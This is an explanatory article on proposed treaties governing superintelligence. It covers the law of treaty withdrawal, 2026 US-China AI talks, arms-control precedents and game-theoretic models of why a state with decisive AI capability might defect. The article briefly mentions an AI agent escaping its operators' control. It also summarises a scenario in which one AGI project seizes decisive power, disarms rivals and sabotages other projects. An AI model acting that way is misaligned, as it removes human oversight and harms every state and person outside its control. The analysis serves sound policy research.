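# Treaties on governing superintelligence and the problem of withdrawal

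## What the proposed agreements would commit states to

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but researchers have proposed several international agreements about it. Under some, states would promise not to build it. Under others, they would build it jointly and share control, or promise to meet later and decide together what to do. None is in force as of December 2026. States could leave or break any of these agreements, and a state whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's may have a strong reason to do so and little to fear from other states.

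### Treaties, parties and AI

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. A state becomes a party by formally consenting, usually by signing the treaty and then ratifying it under its own constitution. Once the treaty is in force, each party is obligated to the others to follow its terms. The treaty does not bind companies or states that never join. Because private firms build most advanced AI, a treaty applies to them only through the laws that the parties pass at home.

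Governments also make agreements that fall short of a treaty. Two presidents may announce an understanding after a summit, or their offices may each publish a list of results. Going back on such an agreement can embarrass a government and damage relations, but it breaks no legal duty. Treaties do create legal duties, and lawyers distinguish breaching a treaty from withdrawing from it. A state breaches a treaty by violating it while still bound by it, and withdraws by declaring its exit, which ends its future duties once the exit takes effect.

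The proposals also rely on the idea that superintelligence might arrive through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Better systems do research faster, and that research produces still better systems. Whether this loop speeds up or slows to a halt depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder and how much compute (AI chips and the data centres that house them) developers can get.

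The loop matters for a treaty because it could turn a gap that looks harmless today into a very large one, even if the state behind doesn't slow down. If two states' AI programmes are six months apart and capability on some measure doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4, but if capability doubles every month, the factor is 64. These numbers are only illustrative, and there is no agreed measure of capability.

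The end point of that process is decisive capability, meaning AI strong enough that its holder could override the combined resistance of all other states. The term describes one state's power relative to the others, so having decisive capability is not the same as having superintelligence. A system that still falls short of humans at some tasks might be enough, if it were good enough at weapons design or cyberattack and nobody else had anything close. And if every major power had superintelligence on the same day, perhaps none would have decisive capability.

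### Three kinds of promise

The most direct commitment is a promise not to build superintelligence, as in the draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The duty applies from the first day, and a party breaks it by taking a prohibited action, possibly in secret.

States that promise to share control assume that someone will build the technology and try to ensure that a joint body does it. One proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the organization that states set up in 1964 to own and run communications satellites together. Under this kind of agreement, the parties have to keep contributing and accept decisions that go against them. The likely violations are also different. A party might run its own rival project, or the country that hosts the data centres might take them over.

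The third option is to put the decision off. Under the proposal for a global convention, states would promise now to deliberate together about how to use much more powerful AI once it is at hand. This promise is probably the easiest to obtain, since nobody has to settle today who gets what. It may also bind states the least, because a state can attend, talk and then ignore the outcome unless it has also promised to hold off in the meantime and to abide by the result.

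A treaty could combine these commitments. A ban could run until a convention agrees on something else, and a joint project would hardly work unless its members also gave up building the same thing on their own.

### Why exit matters more than usual

Suppose twelve states sign two treaties, one limiting their cod catch and one forbidding superintelligence. A party may leave either treaty on a year's notice. Later, one of them, Norland, leaves the cod treaty. It catches more fish, and the other eleven close their ports to its boats or put a tariff on its exports. If that fails, they can try something harsher the next season, when their strength relative to Norland will be about the same.

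Now suppose Norland leaves the AI treaty instead. If its laboratories are about as advanced as everyone else's, the eleven have a year to bargain, cut off its supply of chips or restart their own programmes. But Norland can wait to give notice until its AI systems are already doing most of the research. If it then gains decisive capability in four months, the remaining eight months of notice no longer protect the others.

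As is normal for treaties, leaving the cod treaty does little to reduce the other parties' power to respond, so the threat of a response helps to keep everyone in. Under the AI treaty, the party with the most to gain from leaving may leave just when the others can no longer respond, and all the parties know this when they sign.

The story assumes that Norland's AI improves very fast, that its rivals are well behind, and that they either miss the signs or fail to act on them. If the explosion took ten years, or if two other states were only weeks behind, the AI treaty would be a good deal more like the cod treaty. Much of the disagreement about the proposals is over which of these assumptions to accept.

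### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government has made any of the three promises. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. This request is more modest than a ban, but a government without the means to slow development cannot make a very believable promise to do so. The letter is notable mostly because its signatories work for the companies that pacing would hold back. It does not commit their employers or any state to anything.

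Two months later, the United States and China took up a narrower agenda. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had used the talks, just before the summit, to press for a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the two presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later the US government published its list of results in The White House's *President Donald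 J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

The two governments described the outcome in different words. The American text, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on the technology's dangers and advantages. It schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and adds a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, item seven of eight in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a next exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

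The difference between "by" and "in" is trivial, but the difference over the name matters more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the ministry's English text uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general, including systems already on sale. Neither passage singles out AI that surpasses humans, so the Super Intelligence Dialogue is not, on paper at least, a negotiation about superintelligence.

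Both texts give little detail about what the channel is for. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define "incident", although the US had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and a quick call could well prevent a dangerous mistake if an AI agent escaped its operators' control or a cyberattack looked like the other government's work. A treaty on superintelligence would need a different kind of alert, in which a state reports its own laboratories' breakthroughs, and neither text calls for this.

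The two governments also seem to want different things from the talks. According to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, which goes further than exchanging views. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

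Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Comparing methods would be useful groundwork for a treaty, since parties that cannot agree on how to test a model will struggle to agree on which models to forbid. But it would not limit what either government can build.

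Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of it. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second version is narrower because it would not cover smaller actions.

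The Chinese account of the same meeting is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to communicate and coordinate on AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions or whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. Bessent may still be right, since summit readouts leave a lot out, but the public evidence for the military understanding is one side's description of it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

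Even on its broadest reading, the Shenzhen understanding covers only the use of AI in war. A state could keep a human in every military decision and still build superintelligence as fast as its chips allowed. The September texts do not limit development either, since they set no ceiling on compute, forbid no research and provide for no inspections. Of the three promises, the dialogue comes nearest to joint deliberation, but the two governments have agreed only to exchange views. They have no duty to reach decisions or to wait while they talk, and because the dialogue is not based on a treaty, either could leave at any time without breaching one.

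The United States and China are still competing over AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and the race, and called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi will next meet in mid-December at the summit in Miami of the G20, which the United States has already asked not to govern AI.

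## How states lawfully leave treaties

If the United States and China turned their AI dialogue into a treaty, leaving it would become a legal act with conditions and consequences. Most of the rules on exit come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Negotiators may write almost any exit rule into a treaty, and the Convention mainly covers what they leave out.

The United States has never joined the Convention. It signed in April 1970, but the British foreign ministry's signature list (FCDO 1980) shows no ratification, and it has not ratified since. The Convention's rules therefore apply to the United States only where they are also customary international law, meaning general practice that states accept as a legal duty. Lawyers dispute whether some of the articles below have that status.

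### Leaving on the treaty's own terms

Under Article 54 of the Convention, a party can leave a treaty by following the treaty's exit clause, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 42, any other exit needs a ground in the Convention itself. As Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties*, a state that announces its departure without meeting the treaty's conditions remains a party. It may be in breach if it stops complying.

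Some exit clauses let a party leave whenever it likes, while others forbid exit in the early years or allow it only at fixed intervals. Parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change had to wait three years after it entered into force before giving a year's notice. The United States left this way, rejoined and later gave notice again. Most clauses don't require a reason, and the notice is usually a letter of two or three paragraphs.

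A state can also give notice as a bargaining move, because Article 68 lets it revoke the notice before it takes effect. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) gives the example of the United States, which gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, then revoked it after getting the changes it wanted to the rules on airline liability.

Some treaties make the exit date depend on events. If a state denounces the Geneva Conventions while it is at war, its exit does not take effect until peace returns. A treaty on superintelligence could likewise postpone an exit until, for example, inspectors had confirmed that the leaving state had no prohibited project under way.

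### When the treaty does not mention exit

Negotiators could also leave out the exit clause. Under Article 56, a party to a treaty without one may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state withdrawing under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

Lawyers have long disagreed about which treaties imply such a right. According to Helfer, Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the UN's International Law Commission while it was drafting the rules, tried to settle the question with a list. Waldock thought that states should be able to leave alliances, agreements on technical cooperation and the founding treaties of international organisations, but that disarmament treaties should continue indefinitely. The Commission could not agree on the list, so Article 56 contains only the vaguer test. If Waldock was right,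 a ban on superintelligence would probably be hard to leave, whereas a joint project modelled on Intelsat might include an implied right to leave.

In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General said the country could not leave without every other party's consent, and the committee that oversees the treaty also rejected the withdrawal. North Korea seems to have accepted this, since it submitted an overdue report to the committee in 2000.

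Other states have simply left. Indonesia quit the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies quit the World Health Organization in the 1950s. All of them returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation. A state that abandoned a ban on superintelligence could do lasting harm in much less time. Whether Article 56 is customary law is also in some doubt, so the United States could argue that the article does not bind it.

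### When another party breaks the treaty

Article 60 sets out what the other parties may do after a material breach. A state commits a material breach if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or repudiates the treaty without a legal ground. If Norland had no valid ground for leaving the AI treaty but announced that the treaty no longer applied to it, the announcement would be a material breach even if Norland had not yet trained a forbidden system.

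If one party to a multilateral treaty materially breaches it, the others may unanimously agree to suspend or terminate the treaty, either between themselves and the violator or for everyone. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator on its own. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any of the others may suspend its own performance altogether. A breach of an AI ban probably meets this condition, because a state that keeps its promise while Norland develops the banned AI is in a very different position from the one it agreed to.

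All these responses release states from their own duties. Article 60 does not authorise an attack, a fine or the seizure of Norland's chips. The other eleven parties would gain the right to restart their own AI programmes, which is of very little use if Norland already has decisive capability. The article allows a treaty to include its own remedies, so negotiators who want stronger ones have to write them in.

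Parties that suspend a treaty over another party's breach still take some legal risk if they restart development. Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires them to avoid acts that would tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption, and building superintelligence may well be such an act. Terminating the treaty would avoid this risk but requires their unanimous agreement. They also cannot wait indefinitely to respond, because under Article 45 a party that knows about a breach and carries on as if the treaty were still in operation may lose its right to invoke the breach.

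### Could a state's own breakthrough justify leaving?

Suppose the AI treaty requires a year's notice and Norland wants to leave at once. It might argue that its latest AI breakthrough is a "fundamental change of circumstances" under Article 62. To succeed, Norland would have to show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the extent of the duties still to be performed under the treaty.

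A state also cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach. Norland's argument would fail if it reached its breakthrough through research that the treaty prohibits. It would also fail if the breakthrough depended on an unlawful cyberattack on another party's data centres, because the rule covers breaches of any other international obligation that Norland owes to another party.

Norland has a better case if the work was legal, for example if its researchers stayed below the treaty's compute limit and found a much more efficient training method. But negotiators are likely to expect such discoveries. The draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, bans superintelligence by name and recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms improve. A party to that treaty would struggle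 to argue that either development was unforeseen.

Norland could reply that the parties foresaw steady progress, but not a jump that would leave one state far ahead of the others. It might even find language in the preamble suggesting that they agreed to the treaty because their programmes were roughly equal. It would still struggle to show that its duties had changed. Norland gives up much more by complying after the breakthrough, but its duty to refrain from building superintelligence is the same as before.

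Norland's argument is a bit stronger for a treaty on sharing control. When Norland signed, a duty to contribute its best systems might have meant giving up a small lead, but now it might mean handing over decisive capability. Sharing such power is the treaty's purpose, however. The argument is even weaker for an agreement to deliberate later, because the arrival of much more powerful AI is what triggers the duty to meet.

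Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that Article 62 could more plausibly apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. The parties would not have caused that change, but anyone drafting an AI treaty today would probably foresee it, and Article 62 applies only to changes the parties did not foresee.

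Norland would have little precedent for relying on this doctrine. Helfer's 2005 article cites a legal scholar's conclusion that no state had ever won a court case with it, and that it had no clear diplomatic success. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* treats the rule as established customary law, so the United States could invoke it too, but only in exceptional circumstances. Helfer thinks the doctrine faded because most treaties now have exit clauses, which are simpler to use.

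The procedure is also slow. A state relying on Article 62 must notify the other parties of its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, they have twelve months to find a solution before any of them can request conciliation. Appointing five conciliators can take another four months, and they then have a year to report. A disputed claim could therefore last more than two and a half years and end in a non-binding recommendation. In the earlier example, Norland needed only four months to gain decisive capability, so this timetable would protect the other parties only if Norland chose to respect it.

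### The extraordinary-events clause

Arms control treaties are usually easier to leave because they contain an extraordinary-events clause, which lets a state withdraw if it judges that events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had one, as did the later treaties limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention have similar clauses.

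The ABM Treaty allowed a state to withdraw if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter had jeopardized its supreme interests. The state had to describe those events in its notice, but the lawyer Abram Chayes, whose 1972 analysis Helfer cites, concluded that the withdrawing state alone decides whether they meet each of these conditions.

The clause is nearly self-judging, because normally no court or committee has to approve a state's reasons before it can leave. But the state has to serve out the notice period and give reasons that others can examine and criticise. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) also lists a duty of good faith among the general limits on withdrawal. Other governments can refuse to recognise an exit, as many did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

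This clause gives Norland most of what it can't get under Article 62. The events don't have to be unforeseen, and the clause doesn't expressly exclude events that the leaving state caused. Norland could argue that even a breakthrough at home threatens its supreme interests, because if its researchers have found the new method, a hostile state's researchers soon will too, and waiting would be dangerous. The other parties might think this was a pretext, but under the usual wording they could not overrule Norland.

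Negotiators could narrow the clause by excluding events that the leaving state caused, or by allowing exit only if an independent body confirmed that an outsider was building superintelligence. But a powerful state may want the broader clause because it lets that state decide for itself whether events justify leaving.

### What remains after an exit

Under Article 70, withdrawal does not affect rights and obligations that performance of the treaty has already created, and the departing state must comply in full until its exit takes effect. If Norland trains a prohibited model in the third month of its notice period, it remains legally responsible after it leaves. It is less clear whether Norland would have to delete the model, and a well-drafted treaty would specify this.

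A treaty can also keep particular duties in force after a state leaves. Some investment treaties protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. An AI treaty could similarly require inspections to continue for a set period, or require a departing state to return chips and models it received through a joint project.

Once Norland has withdrawn, it has the same legal position as a state that never signed. Article 34 prevents the parties from imposing duties on an outsider without its consent, and Article 35 requires that consent to be in writing. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still bind outsiders if it becomes customary law. A ban on superintelligence might become customary law if nearly every state observed it as a legal duty, but no such custom exists today.

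The other eleven parties would still owe each other the duty not to build superintelligence. A lawful withdrawal is not a breach, so it does not trigger Article 60, and each of them would normally have to give its own notice to leave. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, by contrast, notice from one party would end the treaty for all of them two years later. Japan eventually gave that notice. Such a rule frees a departing state's rivals at the same moment as the state itself, but it also lets one state end an agreement that the others want to keep.

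### How often states leave

Helfer's 2005 article contains the fullest count of treaty exits. It covers notices that states gave between 1945 and 2004, using records from the United Nations, the International Labour Organization, the Council of Europe and other bodies. Each entry needed at least the treaty's year, the departing country, the year of its notice and the year the exit took effect. The count excludes bilateral treaties, treaties without an exit clause and notices that states later revoked.

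It found 1,547 exits and 32,021 ratifications in the same period, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. States concluded 5,416 multilateral treaties after 1945, and at least one party had left 191 of them, about 3.5 per cent. From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty about once every ten days.

Leaving a treaty is uncommon but ordinary. However, these numbers cannot be used to estimate the odds that a state would leave a treaty on superintelligence. A major power's exit from an arms treaty counts the same as a ministry withdrawing from obsolete labour conventions, and the databases rarely record a motive. They also omit threats to leave and walkouts from treaties that have no exit clause. Older treaties lost parties more often, perhaps because they had become outdated, but they had also had more time to lose them.

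In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty collection and found that 60 per cent had an exit clause. That is about 86 agreements, the number Finke gives for their data on notice periods. Human rights agreements almost always had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the sampled agreements were bilateral, so the sample may be a poor guide to large treaties. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90 per cent.

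A treaty with no withdrawal clause may still expire, which frees its parties. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of a sample of agreements. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal provision, no end date and no escape clause (a clause that lets a state set aside some duties while remaining a party). A permanent ban on superintelligence with no withdrawal or escape clause would therefore be unusual.

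### How three arms treaties ended

The ABM Treaty strictly limited defences against long-range missiles so that neither side would feel safe enough to strike first. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, ending the treaty. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue" states, and that relations with Russia had changed since the Soviet collapse. His case did not depend on a Russian violation. The United States used the treaty's extraordinary-events clause to leave because it wanted to build something the treaty prohibited, which makes this the closest precedent for a state leaving an AI treaty to build superintelligence.

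The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, ended after the United States accused Russia of building and deploying a forbidden missile. Russia denied the accusation. In February 2019 the US government suspended its obligations because of the alleged breach, which legally released it from them at once, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations too, and the treaty ended that August when the US withdrawal took effect.

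New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without either side having withdrawn. It was to last ten years, with an extension of up to five, and the two governments agreed to the full extension in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, alleging American non-compliance, but this did not end the treaty or delay its expiry.

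An end date would weaken an AI treaty, because a state that was pulling ahead could comply until the last day and then refuse to renew. It would not need to break its promise, accuse another party of a breach or invent an extraordinary event to justify withdrawing.

### Why negotiators allow exit at all

The argument for including an exit clause is that states sign more readily if they can leave a treaty that turns out badly. Helfer argues that the option to leave may also let them make deeper commitments, because a mistake would not bind them forever. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes exit as insurance in case other members leave or conditions change. It adds that a long notice period should reassure states by making sudden, opportunistic exits harder.

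This reasoning applies well to superintelligence. No government can know how dangerous the technology will be in ten years, or whether a state outside the treaty will ignore the ban. A government might accept strict inspections and a low limit on compute if it could leave when the ban stopped working, but refuse the same terms if they were permanent. Without a lawful exit, it might also be more inclined to cheat if complying became harder.

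A right to withdraw also lets parties leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Helfer points out that this possibility does damage even if nobody leaves, because states invest less in an agreement they don't expect to last. Under an AI treaty, a government that doubted its partners might keep a research team and a stock of chips ready for a restart. Its partners could see these as preparations to leave and make their own, which would weaken the treaty while everyone was still complying.

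Schmidt, who studied treaties registered with the United Nations, argues that withdrawal damages a state's relations with the other members and that they ratify fewer agreements with it afterwards. These consequences should matter to a country that still needs trade deals and allies, but they will deter it much less if it expects to have decisive capability before the next negotiation.

Negotiators can also make a treaty easy to leave at first and harder to leave later. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* treats the difficulty of leaving as something negotiators can adjust when they bargain with a rising power, and notes that weak agreements often develop into more constraining ones. An AI treaty would have to be tightened while the leading state still had reason to accept stricter terms, and a fast intelligence explosion could leave little time to do so.

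Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice, mainly because an outsider might develop frontier AI. Without that danger, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. This is a sensible reason to include one, but under the usual wording, a party could also withdraw after making a breakthrough itself.

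## Why a dominant state might break its word

Some sceptics think the wording of an exit clause hardly matters. If Norland gains decisive capability, it can leave the AI treaty lawfully, break it openly or ignore it, and the other eleven parties can't do much about it. These sceptics object to the bargain itself because they see a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it.

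### Bargains that a stronger state would not keep

War is expensive, so two states that can foresee roughly how a war would end should both prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two reasons they sometimes fail to. Each side may hide how strong or determined it is, so they disagree about who would win. Even if they agree on all of this, they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

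Fearon's simplest example of the trust problem is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because they can punish cheating later, but here the victim will be dead. If Norland breaks the cod treaty, the other parties can punish it the next season, whereas the parties to the AI treaty might have no later chance to punish a breach.

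The closer parallel to AI is a state whose power is growing. It promises a neighbour that it will make only modest demands in the future. The neighbour knows that the rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and that giving in will then be the neighbour's least bad option. The promise therefore gives little reassurance, and the neighbour may prefer to fight while it still has a decent chance of winning.

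This can happen even if neither side is greedy or misjudges the other. The neighbour fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, as Russia's army grew, Russian leaders might have wanted to promise not to endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, but he doubts that this problem alone caused the First World War.

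Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose that two states divide a prize over many rounds, and that one state's chance of winning a war is about to rise by D. A war would destroy a fraction d of the prize. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now whenever

D(1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, any rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A 40-point rise meets this condition if it happens in a single round, but not if it is spread evenly over eight, because the rising state can then compensate its rival along the way. Powell found the same mechanism in surprise attacks and in disputes over strategic territory, where a large shift in power also happens too quickly for the two sides to manage by bargaining.

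A round in this model is roughly the time the parties need to renegotiate. A treaty body that met every year would be fairly active, but Norland gained decisive capability in only four months, so the whole shift in power could happen between two meetings.

The condition also implies that no shift in power makes fighting worthwhile if war would destroy at least half the prize. States facing a nuclear-armed Norland might therefore decide not to fight. They could instead refuse to sign the treaty, sign it and keep an AI programme in reserve, or try to sabotage Norland's project early. Any of these would weaken or prevent the treaty, even if Norland had meant to comply.

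*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. According to the essay, it is more likely than not that a country building superintelligence alone would gain decisive capability and that no earlier treaty could then constrain it, so other countries would depend on its goodwill. The essay adds that they might happily let a rival build superintelligence if it could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone, since this would be far better than risking a nuclear war. But nobody knows how to give such a guarantee.

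### When would Norland comply?

A simple model makes it easier to see what the sceptics are assuming. Suppose that Norland could break the treaty and seize a prize worth V, while the treaty gives it only a share s of that prize. If Norland breaks the treaty, the others punish it with probability p, at a cost to Norland of C. Norland also puts some value R on keeping its word. It complies only if

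(1 − s)V ≤ pC + R

The left side is what Norland would gain by breaking the treaty, and the right side is what it would expect to lose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100 and the treaty gives Norland 60 per cent of it. Breaking the treaty would gain Norland the other 40, but it would lose 80 if punished. Norland doesn't care at all about keeping its word. When it signs, its AI is no better than anyone else's, and it faces a 60 per cent chance of punishment. The expected loss is 48, so it complies. After a breakthrough, the chance of punishment drops to 10 per cent and the expected loss to 8, so Norland breaks the treaty, even though neither the terms nor its values have changed.

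Norland would stay in the treaty at that point only if the others raised the penalty from 80 to 400, if it valued keeping its word at 32, or if the others offered it 92 per cent of the prize. The last option would leave the other eleven parties with 8 per cent between them, which is the kind of peace that Fearon's declining states fear.

The fall in p matters most in this example, but a lead in AI could change the other terms too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States might reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call one difficulty the power shift problem. States normally hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which requires that the others can respond later. And if AI brings enormous economic growth, a financial penalty that looks ruinous today could be trivial by the time anyone tries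 to collect it.

R may not be stable either. Leaders get replaced, and those who stay may change their minds when they find they could dominate everyone else. Norland could try to prove its sincerity by making a large sacrifice in advance, but Patell and Guest explain why this would be weak evidence. A state planning to dominate the others would gain even more from being left alone in the meantime, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifice. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, concludes that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

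The main proposals try to change different parts of the inequality:

| Proposal | What it tries to change |
|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence before any state has it | Keeps V out of reach and catches violations while p is still high |
| Share control of one international project | Raises s for the members and makes V harder for one of them to seize |
| Promise to decide together later | Leaves s open for now, and needs p or R to stay high until the parties meet |
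| Make each side's computing power destroyable by its rival | Keeps p and C high even if one side pulls ahead |
| Threaten to sabotage a rival's project | Raises p before the rival's lead becomes decisive |
| Rely on reputation and self-restraint | Raises R |

Fearon mentions a way out that fits several of these rows. A rising state can give away or limit the sources of its new strength, and may want to if this saves it from attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some as well. For AI, the equivalent might be handing over chips or trained models. Norland would have to do this before its lead became decisive, because afterwards it would have little to fear from keeping them.

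### How one AI project could become a world government

The sceptics' case is strongest if p falls almost to zero. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people can.

Suppose developers know how to make AGI reliably follow a set of rules. The first project to build it must decide what those rules are and who can change them. The most obvious choice is to give the project's own governing board the final word. The board would then control the AGI and, by default, the more advanced systems that the AGI helps build. If a large enough intelligence explosion followed, the project could soon be so far ahead that nobody else could restrain it.

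Forethought suggests that such a project might be able to automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. It might also stop anyone else from building superintelligence, by sabotage, persuasion or force. The project could still give power back, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to. Forethought calls a project in this position a de facto world government.

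At that point, pC in the inequality is close to zero, leaving only R. It is also no longer clear whose R matters. Norland's parliament may have ratified the treaty and its citizens may want to honour it, but whoever controls the project would make the decision.

This outcome requires an intelligence explosion that is too fast for other states to respond in time and lasts long enough to put the project far ahead of them. The explosion must also be concentrated, meaning the project can keep improving its AI without outside help. Forethought thinks current evidence can't rule out such an explosion, but doesn't claim to know how likely one is.

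The need for concentration may be the easiest of these to question today. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage describes a chip supply chain that includes American designers, a Taiwanese manufacturer and a Dutch maker of machine tools. A government whose AI project relied on such a chain would need other countries' cooperation. Forethought notes that these countries could withhold essential components, or threaten war, until the leader gave them access to its models.

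A private company is even less likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. But a coalition of states might include the entire chip supply chain and have fewer powerful enemies. This complicates proposals to share control, since the coalition would be better protected against any one member but harder for outsiders to check.

Inspections would not necessarily solve the problem of timing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to AGI, finds that verification slows the race during development but adds instability at the final "breakout" stage. At that stage, p in the compliance inequality may be about to fall, so a party that has complied for years could have its strongest reason to cheat.

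### Why good compliance records may mislead

The record of other treaties might seem to refute the sceptics. Helfer's count shows that states rarely withdraw from them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, among others, have also argued that states generally comply with their treaties and rarely break them on purpose, and that enforcement has contributed little to this compliance.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually good but question what follows from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, finds few in either, and concludes that orchestras don't need to rehearse. But the orchestra with less rehearsal time may have chosen easier music.

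States choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. If most treaties are shallow, states can comply without changing much, and a good record of compliance is weak evidence of how they would treat a deep one.

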